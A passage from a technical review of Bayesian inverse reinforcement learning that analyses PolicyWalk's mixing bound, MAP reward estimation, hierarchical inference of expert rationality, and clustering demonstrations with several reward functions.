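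PolicyWalk stores a policy so that it does not have to plan from scratch for every proposed reward function. Under a fixed policy, state values are linear in the rewards, so raising one state's reward by δ raises the value of every state by δ times the expected discounted number of visits from there to the changed state. If the sampler has those visit numbers, it can update all the values with one multiplication and one addition per state.

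The check in step 3 is exact. A policy that passes it is optimal, so its Q-values can be used in the likelihood. When the check fails, R and R′ still differ in only one state's reward, so the new policy usually resembles the old one. Ramachandran and Amir therefore expect a few rounds of policy iteration to be enough.

They do not report how often the check failed or how much time the trick saved. Michini says only that starting from the previous solution sometimes saves time. A small δ makes policy changes rarer but slows the walk across the space, and the sampler must still examine every state and action for every proposal. Storing the policy reduces the computation in each step but not the number of steps, which is the subject of the paper's main theoretical result.

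### Near-log-concavity and the mixing theorem

A random walk has mixed when the distribution of its position is within some small distance ε of the distribution it is meant to sample. Vempala explains that a walk mixes slowly if the space has a bottleneck, meaning two regions that each hold substantial probability but that the walk rarely crosses between. A log-concave density, such as the normal distribution, has no valleys that could create a bottleneck. Along any straight line, the graph of its logarithm never dips below the chord between two of its points.

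In 1991 the computer scientists Applegate and Kannan proved that a grid walk mixes in a polynomial number of steps on log-concave densities. As *Sampling and Integration of Logconcave Functions* (2024) explains, the grid has to be fine enough for the density to change by at most a small constant factor within a cell. Ramachandran and Amir use a version of the result that tolerates some departure from log-concavity. Let f be the logarithm of the density on a cube whose N coordinates run from −d to d. Suppose that f changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate, and dips below its chords by at most κ:

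f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y) − κ, for every λ between 0 and 1

Then the number of steps needed is of the order of

N² d² L² e^(2κ) log(1/ε).

"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that PolicyWalk's samples converge to the posterior over rewards in O(N² log 1/ε) steps if the prior is uniform and Rmax is at most a constant multiple of 1/N. Here N is the number of states, Rmax is the largest absolute reward allowed in any state, and ε is the sampling error.

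The proof takes f(R) to be β times the sum of Q* over the observations. It then picks any policy π and defines f_π(R) as the same sum with the Q-values of π. Because f_π is linear in the rewards, it never dips below its chords, and because no policy beats the optimal one, f_π is never above f. The two functions also cannot be far apart. Every Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1−γ) and Rmax/(1−γ), so with N observations the sums differ by at most

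κ = 2βN Rmax/(1−γ).

So f lies in a band of thickness κ above a linear function, and it falls at most κ below any of its chords. If Rmax is 1/N, then N cancels and κ is a constant. Since d is of order 1/N and L is of order N, the whole expression is of order N².

The proof's derivation of L has a gap that can be fixed. It divides the largest possible difference in f by the size of the cube, but this bounds only an average slope, and f could be steeper over short distances. However, changing every reward by at most δ changes each Q* by at most δ/(1−γ), so L is at most βN/(1−γ). This is of order N, as the proof requires.

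The proof also implicitly assumes that the number of observations equals the number of states. With k observations, the N in the formula for κ becomes k, so the guarantee gets weaker with every additional observation of the same environment.

### The constant hidden in the bound

The O notation omits the factor e^(2κ). With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a reward bound of 1/N, the paper's formula gives κ = 2/0.1 = 20, and e^40 is about 2 × 10¹⁷. A computer taking a million steps a second would need more than 7,000 years to take that many steps. With γ = 0.99, κ is 200 and the factor exceeds 10¹⁷³. A similar calculation for γ = 0.9 that includes the normalising term missing from the proof gives a κ of 18 with two actions and at most 36 with more.

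This is an upper bound, and the real walk may mix far sooner. But the exponential factor partly reflects a real obstacle. A κ of 20 allows two equal peaks separated by a valley where the density is 485 million times lower, and a walk that moves in short steps would seldom get across. A later bound has an exponential factor too. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) analyses hit-and-run, a walk that can jump to any point on a random line through its present position. The paper's bound contains e^(6κ), which would be e^120 here, though it was aimed at densities with a much smaller κ.

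The density in the proof has no such valley, because the proof leaves out the normalising term. From any grid point, the walk can reach the corner where every reward is Rmax without the density ever decreasing. Yet Ramachandran and Amir describe the posterior in IRL as typically multimodal, and give this as a reason to prefer its mean to its highest point. Under a uniform prior, only the normalising term can create separate peaks.

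Where the theorem applies, its guarantee is also weaker than that of simple rejection sampling, which needs no random walk. If κ is 20, the log-density varies by at most 20 over the whole cube. One can then draw a reward function from the uniform prior, plan for it, and keep it with a probability proportional to its likelihood. Each reward function kept is an exact, independent sample from the posterior. In the worst case this takes an average of e^20, or about 485 million, attempts per sample, regardless of the number of states, though each attempt needs a full planning step.

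### Why rescaling does not rescue the theorem

Ramachandran and Amir say that the bound of 1/N is not really a restriction, because one can rescale the rewards after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. Rescaling does preserve the optimal policy, but the scale of the rewards affects the posterior, since the likelihood depends on β times the Q-values. If all rewards are divided by 100 and β stays the same, the likelihood describes an expert who is much more prone to mistakes.

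With 100 states, a reward bound of 0.01, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the optimal Q-values of two actions in the same state can differ by at most 0.18. An expert with two actions then picks the better one at most 54.5 per cent of the time. With 1,000 states the figure is 50.5 per cent, barely better than chance.

To model the same expert after dividing the rewards by some number, the observer has to multiply β by that number, which restores the original κ. For rewards bounded by 1, κ is 20N, so the factor in the bound becomes e^(40N), exponential in the number of states. The theorem therefore covers only posteriors whose log-density varies over all possible reward functions by at most a fixed constant that doesn't depend on N. This excludes posteriors based on demonstrations that reveal a good deal about many states.

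### How the walk behaves in practice

Michini ran PolicyWalk on a grid of 225 cells divided into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. He used a prior with peaks at zero and at the two extreme rewards, so the theorem does not apply. His other settings (β = 0.95, γ = 0.93, rewards of at most 0.01 and 5,000 observations) give a κ of about 1,360 in the formula, which makes the bound useless. The walk still seemed to settle after about 600 steps.

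The number of demonstrated actions that disagreed with the optimal policy for the walk's current reward settled, but this is a much weaker condition than mixing. Six hundred proposals spread over 225 states come to fewer than three per state, so the rewards of most states had little chance to change. The count also levelled off at about 500 disagreements out of 5,000, of which the simulated expert's random actions explain at most 250, since it acted randomly only 5 per cent of the time.

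Michini noticed that the rewards of states far from any demonstration kept changing during sampling. Changing such a reward has almost no effect on the likelihood, so the sampler nearly always accepts the change. This is correct, because the demonstrations provide little information about those states and the posterior over their rewards is wide. But averaging over a wide posterior takes many steps, and most of the sampler's computation goes to these states.

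*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* reports that, in exploratory tests of the 2007 method, an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings sampler was sufficient and the starting point was the most important factor. Metropolis–Hastings is the general accept-or-reject scheme of which PolicyWalk is a special case. For the main comparison, the sampler started from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm and drew 10,000 samples. A walk that has mixed no longer depends on its starting point, so the importance of the starting point suggests that some of the exploratory runs had not mixed.

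Michini and How, in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (2012), judged the original algorithm too inefficient for even moderately large problems. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses PolicyWalk for one of its environments, but replaces the grid with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that follows the slope of the log-posterior and so can make long moves in all coordinates at once.

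### The experiments of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states, drawing the true reward of each state independently from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. The first used Q-learning, which improves estimates of the Q-values by trial and error. They controlled its learning rate so that it came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The second maximised its total reward over only the next few steps, slightly fewer than the task required. None of the experiments used human or animal data.

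Neither expert chooses actions by the softmax rule, and the sampler used a uniform prior although the true rewards were Gaussian. Both of the method's assumptions were therefore somewhat wrong, which makes the experiment a fairer test than a simulation that matches the model exactly.

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's algorithm on two measures. Reward loss was the average distance between the estimated and true reward vectors, and policy loss was the loss in value, summed over all states. The Bayesian method did better on both measures for both experts, and Ramachandran and Amir call the improvement substantial. They present the results only as plots, without error bars or a table of numbers. They also leave out β, the step size and the number of steps per run, so a reader cannot tell whether the walks on 1,000 states had come close to mixing.

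Policy loss is the more informative of the two measures because the posterior mean has a built-in advantage on reward loss. An estimate with all rewards close to zero can be nearer to the true rewards than one with larger values, even if it provides less information about what the expert wants. Policy loss doesn't favor small estimates in this way. Still, the comparison suited the Bayesian method because both experts made mistakes, which Ng and Russell's basic algorithm does not allow for.

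In a separate experiment, Ramachandran and Amir checked the posterior itself on an MDP with 16 states. They compared the sampler's output with the generated rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. This is a good test because it finds the right answer by simulating the expert, without relying on the likelihood formula. They plotted the rewards of two arbitrarily chosen states and judged the two clouds of points to be very close, but they judged by eye and looked at only two of the 16 coordinates. The axes of the plots run from −1 to 1, while the theorem would require rewards of the order of 1/16, so if the sampler worked on that scale, the guarantee doesn't explain why.

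### A prior for adventure games

The last experiment replaced the independent priors with one that encodes knowledge about the task. The task was a computer adventure game in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state is described by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a particular place, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. Two states are neighbours if they differ in a single fact. Neighbours often have similar rewards, because most facts are irrelevant at any given moment. Once the agent picks up the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether the door is locked.

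To express this, Ramachandran and Amir borrowed the Ising model, which physicists use to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up:

P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly the rewards of neighbouring states affect each other, and H shifts all rewards up or down. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbouring rewards to agree.

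Ramachandran and Amir generated games by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge, and compared the Ising prior with uniform and Gaussian priors. The Ising prior gave a clearly lower reward loss. They do not report policy loss for this experiment, or the values of J and H. The result makes sense because the Ising prior lets evidence about one state's reward inform the estimates for neighbouring states, as shared feature weights do in a linear reward.

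The formula is an odd fit for rewards, though. In a magnet each atom points either up or down, but a reward can be any number, and the product R(s)R(s′) favours neighbouring rewards that are large and have the same sign over ones that are merely similar. With J = −1 and H = 0, the pair of rewards (1, 1) gets a weight of 2.7, (0, 0) gets 1, and (1, −1) gets 0.37. Two neighbouring empty corridors with zero reward get no extra weight for matching, although most of a dungeon presumably consists of such places.

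This prior also makes sampling harder. When H = 0, it has two equal peaks, one where every reward is at its maximum and one where every reward is at its minimum. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states and 5,120 neighbouring pairs, so with J = −1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the prior density at each peak is e^5120 times its value where all rewards are zero. A walk that changes one reward at a time would practically never get from one peak to the other unless the demonstrations outweighed the prior. The mixing theorem does not cover this case because it holds only for the uniform prior.

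## 2011: the single most probable reward

PolicyWalk may need thousands of planning steps to estimate the posterior mean. In 2011 Choi and Kim proposed instead finding the reward function at which the posterior is highest, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward. This takes far less computation, but their main argument was that the posterior mean can imply behaviour that contradicts the demonstrations.

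### The rewards that fit a policy

A policy π is optimal exactly when no action in any state beats the policy's own choice:

R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) Vπ(s′) ≤ Vπ(s), for every state s and action a

Under a fixed policy the state values are weighted sums of the rewards, so each of these inequalities is linear in R. Choi and Kim stack them into one matrix expression:

[I − (I_A − γT)(I − γTπ)⁻¹Eπ] R ≤ 0

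Eπ picks out the reward of the policy's action in each state, (I − γTπ)⁻¹ turns those rewards into state values, and I_A copies each state's value once for every action. The 2011 paper calls this the reward optimality condition, and it calls the set of rewards that satisfy it the reward optimality region of π. The condition extends Ng and Russell's 2000 condition to rewards that depend on the action. Recent papers such as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) call the same set the feasible set of an optimal expert.

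The region has flat faces that all pass through the all-zero reward. It is also convex, meaning the average of any rewards inside it lies inside it too.

### A mean that contradicts the expert

Choi and Kim's example has five states in a row, s₁ to s₅, with γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves the agent one state right with probability 0.6 and one state left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always takes it to s₁. The true reward is 0.1 at s₁, 1 at s₅ and 0 in between, and the optimal policy takes a₁ everywhere. The observer knows the three middle rewards and has seen the optimal action in every state. It must infer R(s₁) and R(s₅), which lie between 0 and 1. The priors are Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred on the true values.

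If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, the reward optimality condition reduces to R(s₁) ≤ 0.26 R(s₅). The true reward easily satisfies this condition, but the posterior mean violates it, and the mean's optimal policy takes a₂ in s₁. With a uniform prior, the mean does worse, and its optimal policy takes a₂ in both s₁ and s₂. The MAP reward leads to the expert's policy under either prior.

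An agent that makes this mistake takes a₂ in s₁, never leaves, and collects 0.1 at each step for a total of 1.0. The optimal policy earns 2.14 from s₁.

Choi and Kim explain that the posterior mean minimises an error averaged over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that contradict the demonstrations. They regard the MAP reward as more robust because it depends on the posterior at a single point. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeat this argument.

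### Why the 2007 theorem still holds

The example is consistent with the theorem that planning with the posterior mean minimises the expected loss. The theorem is about the loss averaged over all rewards, weighted by posterior probability, whereas Choi and Kim score both policies against one reward they picked. If someone drew many true rewards from the prior and simulated an expert who fits the likelihood for each, the posterior mean's policy would do at least as well on average as the MAP policy.

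The true reward they picked also favors the MAP estimate. They write that the prior mean equals the true reward, but this holds only before they restrict the rewards to between 0 and 1. Cutting the Gaussians off there moves the prior mean to about (0.47, 0.54), far outside the region, but leaves the prior's peak at the true reward.

Under the uniform prior there is no such peak, and the MAP reward still gives the right policy. The likelihood is highest at R(s₁) = 0 and R(s₅) = 1, where a₁ is optimal in every state. The mean fails because 70 per cent of the possible reward pairs make a₂ optimal in every state, and only 13 per cent make a₁ optimal in every state. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that a uniform prior over a cube of rewards can make some policies more probable than others. Five observed actions are too few to outweigh the imbalance in this prior. With β = 1, their probability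 is 0.19 under the true reward and 0.015 under a reward of 0.5 at both ends.

More demonstrations would solve the problem. As the posterior concentrates on rewards that fit the expert's policy, its mean must move into the region of such rewards, because that region is convex. Lazzati and Metelli work directly in this limit, averaging only over rewards that are compatible with the expert's policy. They prove that if the model of the expert is right, a policy that is optimal for this average is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. For an expert who makes no mistakes, the rescaled average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others in every state the expert visits. Their result answers the 2011 objection, but in a new environment such a reward mostly makes the machine repeat the expert's actions.

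Examples in which the MAP reward fails are just as easy to build. If the expert never errs and the prior is Gaussian, the posterior is that Gaussian cut off at the faces of the region. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) shows that finding its peak is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve reliably. But if the Gaussian is centred on zero, the peak is the all-zero reward, which satisfies every inequality. For the cleaning robot, which goes to the dock and stays there, a standard Gaussian prior for each room gives a MAP reward of 0 for both rooms, which permits any behaviour. The posterior mean is −0.56 for the hall and 0.56 for the dock, and planning with it reproduces what the robot did.

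Therefore, neither estimate is safer in general. The mean is better for someone who trusts the prior and cares about average performance. The MAP reward can do better when there is little data and the prior puts most of its probability on rewards that contradict that data.

### What a single reward leaves out

Ramachandran and Amir had preferred the mean because the posterior typically has several peaks. The highest peak alone can omit useful information, as the left-right problem shows. Under the prior that makes rewards rare, the most probable reward after three lefts is zero on both sides, so an agent that plans with it is indifferent between left and right. But the posterior gives far more probability to a reward on the left alone than to one on the right alone, so going left is clearly better.

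A single reward also gives no indication of how wrong it might be. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compute cautious policies that do as well as possible in the worst tenth of cases under the posterior. Computing such a policy requires more than the MAP reward.

Another drawback is that the peak can move when the same rewards are expressed on a different scale. A density measures probability per unit of length, so stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others can shift the peak without changing the probability of any outcome. Suppose the posterior density of a positive reward r is proportional to r × exp(−r), which peaks at r = 1. The density of log r peaks where r = 2. *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation* (2020) calls this lack of invariance a key drawback of MAP estimates, and Druilhet and Marin (2007), in *Invariant HPD credible sets and MAP estimators*, propose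 a version that avoids it.

The posterior mean also depends on the scale used for the reward, as Jermyn (2005) points out in *Invariant Bayesian Estimation on Manifolds*. In the same example, the mean of r is 2, but averaging log r and converting back gives 1.53. For apprenticeship learning, however, it makes sense to average the reward itself because the value of a policy is linear in the reward. There is no comparable reason to look for the posterior's peak on one scale rather than another.

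This matters in IRL because a reward for each state and action corresponds to exactly one set of optimal Q-values, and an algorithm can search for either. For the cleaning robot with γ = 0.9, switching from rewards to Q-values multiplies the density by 0.1 wherever the best policy is to go to the dock and stay, and by 0.01 wherever the best policy is to stay put in both rooms. So the most probable reward and the most probable Q-values can imply different policies, even though they come from the same posterior.

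### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim's other argument for the MAP reward is that it unifies the field. Most earlier IRL algorithms maximise a score for how well a reward fits the demonstrations, often minus a penalty on the reward. If the exponential of the score counts as a likelihood and the exponential of the negative penalty as a prior, the algorithm's answer is a MAP reward. They write the likelihood as

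P(D | R) ∝ exp(β f(D,R))

and list the function f and the prior for five algorithms.

| Algorithm | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled trajectories | Expert's estimated value minus the optimal value under R | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The learned policy's lead over the expert on its worst feature | Uniform |
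| Policy matching | Minus the squared gap between predicted and observed action frequencies | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

Each proof takes only a few lines because, under a uniform prior, the MAP reward is the reward that maximises f. Almost any optimisation method would therefore fit the scheme. Only the maximum-entropy likelihood is a probability of the demonstrations under a stated model of the expert. The others are scores that Choi and Kim exponentiate without computing a normalising term, which would generally depend on R.

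Still, the translation helps show what an algorithm assumes. If the expert is faultless and the observer knows the expert's value exactly, the score in the first two rows of the table is 0 for rewards under which the expert is optimal and negative for all others. A uniform prior leaves the rewards that score 0 tied, including the all-zero reward, while a Gaussian prior centred on zero favours the all-zero reward. Maximum margin planning therefore needs its loss term, which makes the expert beat other policies by a margin, but the equivalence omits that term. The squared version also needs a minus sign that Choi and Kim leave out. As printed, it favours rewards that fit worse.

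Ramachandran and Amir had already linked Ng and Russell's method for a fully known policy to the Laplace prior in 2007. Rawat and Rust conclude from this that maximising the margin implicitly assumes sparse rewards, with most equal to zero. However, the Laplace prior accounts only for the penalty on large rewards, not for the margin, and Ramachandran and Amir's paper includes no proof of the link.

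In the cleaning robot example, with β = 1, the softmax likelihood and a penalty of 0.5 per unit of reward, the posterior is highest when the dock's reward exceeds the hall's by 1.06. With the same penalty, Ng and Russell's rule gives a difference of 2, the largest possible when rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The results differ because the margin in Ng and Russell's rule grows in proportion to the difference in reward, whereas the softmax probability of the right action levels off as it approaches 1.

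### Climbing to the peak

To find the MAP reward, Choi and Kim start from a reward function and repeatedly take a small step in the direction that increases the posterior fastest. This requires the slope of Q* with respect to the rewards, which may not exist everywhere because planning takes a maximum over actions.

In fact, the maximum causes trouble only at isolated boundaries. The value of any fixed policy is linear in R, and V* is the largest of these linear functions, so V* consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. In the five-state chain,

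V*(s₁) = the larger of 2.74 R(s₁) + 1.87 R(s₅) and 10 R(s₁).

The left-hand expression is the value of taking a₁ everywhere, and 10 R(s₁) is the value of staying in s₁ forever. They are equal at R(s₁) = 0.26 R(s₅), the boundary of the reward optimality region. In any finite MDP, V* and Q* are likewise convex functions of R that are linear inside each region and change slope only where regions meet. The boundaries have zero volume, so Q* is differentiable almost everywhere. On a boundary, the algorithm can use the slope of either adjoining piece.

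Inside a region, the slope of V*(s) with respect to a reward is the expected discounted number of times the optimal policy will collect that reward from s onwards. The slope of Q*(s,a) is the same count when the agent takes a first. For the softmax likelihood, each observed pair (s,a) then contributes

β × [slope of Q*(s,a) − Σ P(b | s,R) × slope of Q*(s,b)], summing over all actions b.

Each step raises the rewards that the expert's action leads to more often than the model's average action does, and lowers those it leads to less often. The calculation also adds the slope of the log-prior.

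Computing the visit counts takes a planning step and a matrix inversion. To avoid repeating them, the algorithm stores every optimal policy it finds, together with the matrix H that defines the policy's region. After each step it checks whether H × R ≤ 0 for the current policy and then for the other stored ones. If a policy passes, it is optimal for the new reward, and the algorithm reuses that policy's slopes. This caching made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. PolicyWalk stores only its latest policy.

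An uphill search is guaranteed to find the maximum only if the log-posterior is concave, with no separate peaks. The convexity of Q* does not guarantee this, and Choi and Kim accept that the method may stop at a local optimum. They report that these local optima usually lie inside the reward optimality region and work better than the posterior mean in practice.

### Grids and a racetrack

They tested this on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 per cent of its moves sent it in a random direction instead. The reward was linear, with one weight for each region of the grid. Problems had between 36 and 1,024 unknown weights, and the maximum was one for each cell of the larger grid. An optimal expert demonstrated 10 trajectories of 50 steps each.

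The fairest comparison is between the posterior mean, estimated by MCMC, and the MAP reward for the same likelihood and prior. Choi and Kim report both in eight cases. The weight error is the distance between the true and learned weights, and the value loss is how much value the learned policy loses under the true reward.

| Prior | Grid | Weights | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
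|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24×24 | 36 | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 24×24 | 144 | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Uniform | 32×32 | 64 | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| Uniform | 32×32 | 256 | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Gaussian | 24×24 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian | 24×24 | 144 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian | 32×32 | 64 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
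| Gaussian | 32×32 | 256 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Choi and Kim write that the MAP reward was consistently better than the mean on both measures, which is true for the Gaussian prior but not for the uniform one. Under the uniform prior, the MAP weights are a third to a half further from the true weights than the mean is in all four cases, and on the larger grid with 64 weights the MAP policy loses more than four times as much value as the mean's policy. The larger weight errors are expected, because the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error.

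The weight errors under the Gaussian prior are weaker evidence for the method than they seem. The MAP error divided by the square root of the number of weights is close to 0.1 in nearly every case, including those with 576 weights (an error of 2.40) and 1,024 weights (3.17). Choi and Kim say that they drew the true weights from a Gaussian with a variance of 0.1. If 0.1 was instead the standard deviation, guessing zero for every weight would give errors of about 2.4 and 3.2, so the method would have learned almost nothing about the size of the individual weights. If 0.1 was the variance, the method would have had to estimate 1,024 weights as precisely as 256 from 500 observed steps, which is hard to believe. Maximum margin planning also had small weight errors, but its policies were among the worst in the test.

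The value losses are better evidence, and they are lower for the MAP reward in seven cases out of eight. This does not refute the 2007 theorem, because although the Gaussian prior was the true one, the likelihood was wrong: the expert was optimal and did not choose by the softmax rule. The sampled mean may also have been inaccurate, which could explain why its loss was four times as high with 36 weights (2.21) as with 144 (0.54). The figures are averages over ten sets of demonstrations, without error bars.

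The MAP search was faster than sampling, which needed many more iterations, each with its own planning step. The gap in computing time widened as the number of weights grew. For 576 and 1,024 weights, Choi and Kim report no results for the mean, while the MAP policies under the Gaussian prior had losses of only 0.40 and 0.87.

Their other test was a simplified car race with 3,150 states, each defined by the car's position and velocity. Steering and braking worked 90 per cent of the time at low speed and 60 per cent at high speed. The reward had five features: reaching a goal, leaving the track, and driving on the track at zero, low or high speed. For an expert who preferred low speed, both estimates led to the expert's policy. The other expert gave weight 1 to the goal, 0.1 to high speed and 0 to the other three features.

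| | Goal weight | High-speed weight | Steps to goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 1.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP reward | 1.00 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |

The MAP policy was much closer to the expert's, and the differences in the table's step counts are statistically significant. But the two learned rewards are nearly the same, and both give high speed about three times too much weight. The mean reward gives high speed slightly more weight relative to the goal, which led the car to spend six more steps at high speed. The result therefore depends on how sensitive the policy on this racetrack is to a small change in one weight, and it is weak evidence that MAP rewards are better in general.

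### Inferring how fallible the expert is

Both estimates depend on β, which the observer has to fix in advance. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2014, in print 2015) infer β together with the reward. They give β a prior proportional to exp(−β) and maximize the posterior jointly over β and the reward weights.

The demonstrations alone cannot determine β, because doubling the rewards and halving β predicts the same behaviour. The priors alone determine how much of an expert's consistency the method attributes to skill and how much to strong preferences. The estimated β is therefore meaningful only alongside the estimated rewards. The joint peak also depends on the choice of scale, such as searching over β or log β. *Hyperparameter estimation in Bayesian MAP estimation* describes this problem as particularly significant for hierarchical priors.

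The model has another layer, intended to make the answer less sensitive to a badly chosen reward prior. Each reward weight has a Gaussian prior whose mean and variance are themselves unknown. Choi and Kim want to learn this prior from the demonstrations, but each weight has its own mean and variance, so each pair must be learned from a single weight. Averaging over the unknown means and variances gives each weight a fixed prior, a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom. This prior tolerates occasional large weights far better than a Gaussian does, but evidence about one weight does not change the prior for any other.

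In this paper Choi and Kim stop using the distance between rewards as a measure, because it can give meaningless results, and use the loss in value averaged over all states instead. On a 24 by 24 grid with 144 weights, they compared the hierarchical model with their 2011 method at β = 1, with MCMC and with maximum-entropy IRL. Both MAP methods beat MCMC, which they take as evidence that the MAP reward is more effective than the mean. However, they stopped the sampler at 20,000 iterations. If each proposal changes one weight, as in PolicyWalk, that is about 140 proposals per weight, and the sampler may not have mixed.

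The comparison with a fixed β is more convincing, since both methods use the same kind of search. When the expert was optimal, the hierarchical model's estimate of β rose far above 1, and the model clearly outperformed the version with β = 1, roughly matching maximum-entropy IRL. Choi and Kim then simulated experts who picked at random among all actions whose value was within ε of the best. With β fixed at 1, the loss was lowest at the ε that suited this β and rose on either side. The hierarchical model had the lowest loss of the three at every ε. When ε was large, all three methods found better policies than the expert's.

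None of them could improve on an expert who planned only a few steps ahead. Such an expert makes mistakes by ignoring distant rewards, and no single value of β describes those mistakes.

The last test measured how well the methods predicted turns and routes, using GPS records of 1,861 trips by 20 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,518 road segments. The hierarchical model was the most accurate, followed by the version with fixed β. Maximum-entropy IRL did worse than a simple reward based on how often drivers used each type of road. Ziebart and colleagues had found the opposite order in Pittsburgh, where their path model beat a model of single actions, so it remains unclear from taxi data which likelihood describes drivers better.

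## 2011 and 2012: demonstrations with several reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir's method and the MAP search both assume that a single reward function generated all the demonstrations. But recorded behaviour often comes from several people, or from one person whose aims change. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who wants to reach the shop safely one day and a meeting quickly the next.

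Suppose two drivers repeatedly catch up with slower cars and either overtake or stay behind. Under the fast driver's reward, the Q-value of overtaking is higher by 2. Under the cautious driver's reward, the Q-value of staying behind is higher by 2. With β = 1, each driver takes the preferred action 88 per cent of the time. If an observer pools equally many decisions from both drivers, about half are to overtake, so the single reward that fits best gives the two actions equal Q-values. That reward implies a 50 per cent chance of overtaking, although the fast driver overtakes 88 per cent of the time and the cautious driver 12 per cent.

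Inferring a reward from each trip separately avoids the mixing but leaves very little data for each reward. On a trip with three such decisions, the fast driver has only a 68 per cent chance of overtaking every time, and about one in 25 of the fast driver's trips looks more cautious than fast.

### Separate rewards under a shared prior

In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give each demonstration its own reward function. They treat the prior over reward functions as unknown, and the observer updates its belief about the prior using all the demonstrations, so each one affects the rewards inferred for the others. If most drivers in the data dislike overtaking, the observer will assume that a driver with only one recorded trip probably dislikes it too.

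In the first of the two models, the rewards of the states are non-negative and sum to 1. Fixing the sum separates the size of the rewards from β, which can differ between demonstrations. The simplest algorithm draws many complete sets of priors, reward functions and β values at random, plans for each reward function, and weights each set by the probability it gives to all the demonstrations. This becomes inefficient as data accumulate, because very few random sets fit all the demonstrations. The algorithm also converged slowly when the demonstrations were long.

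Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's second model does not use the softmax. It first computes a posterior over the expert's policy, then assigns higher probability to rewards under which the probable policies lose little value. The observer must specify in advance how far from optimal the expert is likely to be. For a finite list of candidate rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the expected sampling error in the state values. With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 sampled policies, the bound is 0.70, while state values can reach 20.

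They tested the first model on random MDPs with one 50-step demonstration per task. Its policies lost less value than those of a model with one shared reward, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. The test favoured the method because the simulated rewards came from the family of priors it assumed.

### A fixed number of clusters

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim object that this approach does not try to group trajectories with the same or similar rewards. For example, it produces ten separate reward estimates from ten trips by the same fast driver.

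Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do group them. The observer chooses a number of clusters, K, and all trajectories in a cluster share one reward. Their algorithm uses expectation maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's current share of the data times the probability of the trajectory's actions under the cluster's reward.
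2. Set each cluster's share to the average of these probabilities, and refit its reward to all the trajectories, weighted by the same probabilities.

If a driver overtakes twice and stays behind once on a trip, those actions have a probability of 0.092 under the fast driver's reward and 0.013 under the cautious driver's. If the two clusters have equal shares, the trip counts 88 per cent towards the fast cluster and 12 per cent towards the cautious one.

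In one test, two simulated experts crossed a small grid with puddles, one avoiding the puddles and the other ignoring them. With K set to 5, EM sorted the 12 trajectories correctly and returned five policies, three of which duplicated the other two. In another test, one person acted out four driving styles in a highway simulator. To imitate a new driver, the algorithm computed the probability that the driver's trip belonged to each cluster, then planned with the average of the cluster rewards, weighted by those probabilities. The resulting policy did better than policies learned from the new trip alone or from all the data pooled.

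EM finds one best-fitting reward per cluster rather than a posterior over rewards. It also needs a full run of IRL for every cluster in every round. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) later reduced this computation by not solving each IRL problem completely. Setting the number of clusters, K, too high did no harm in the puddle test, but in the simulated robot tasks of *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong K made both the grouping and the learned rewards worse.

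### Inferring the number of clusters

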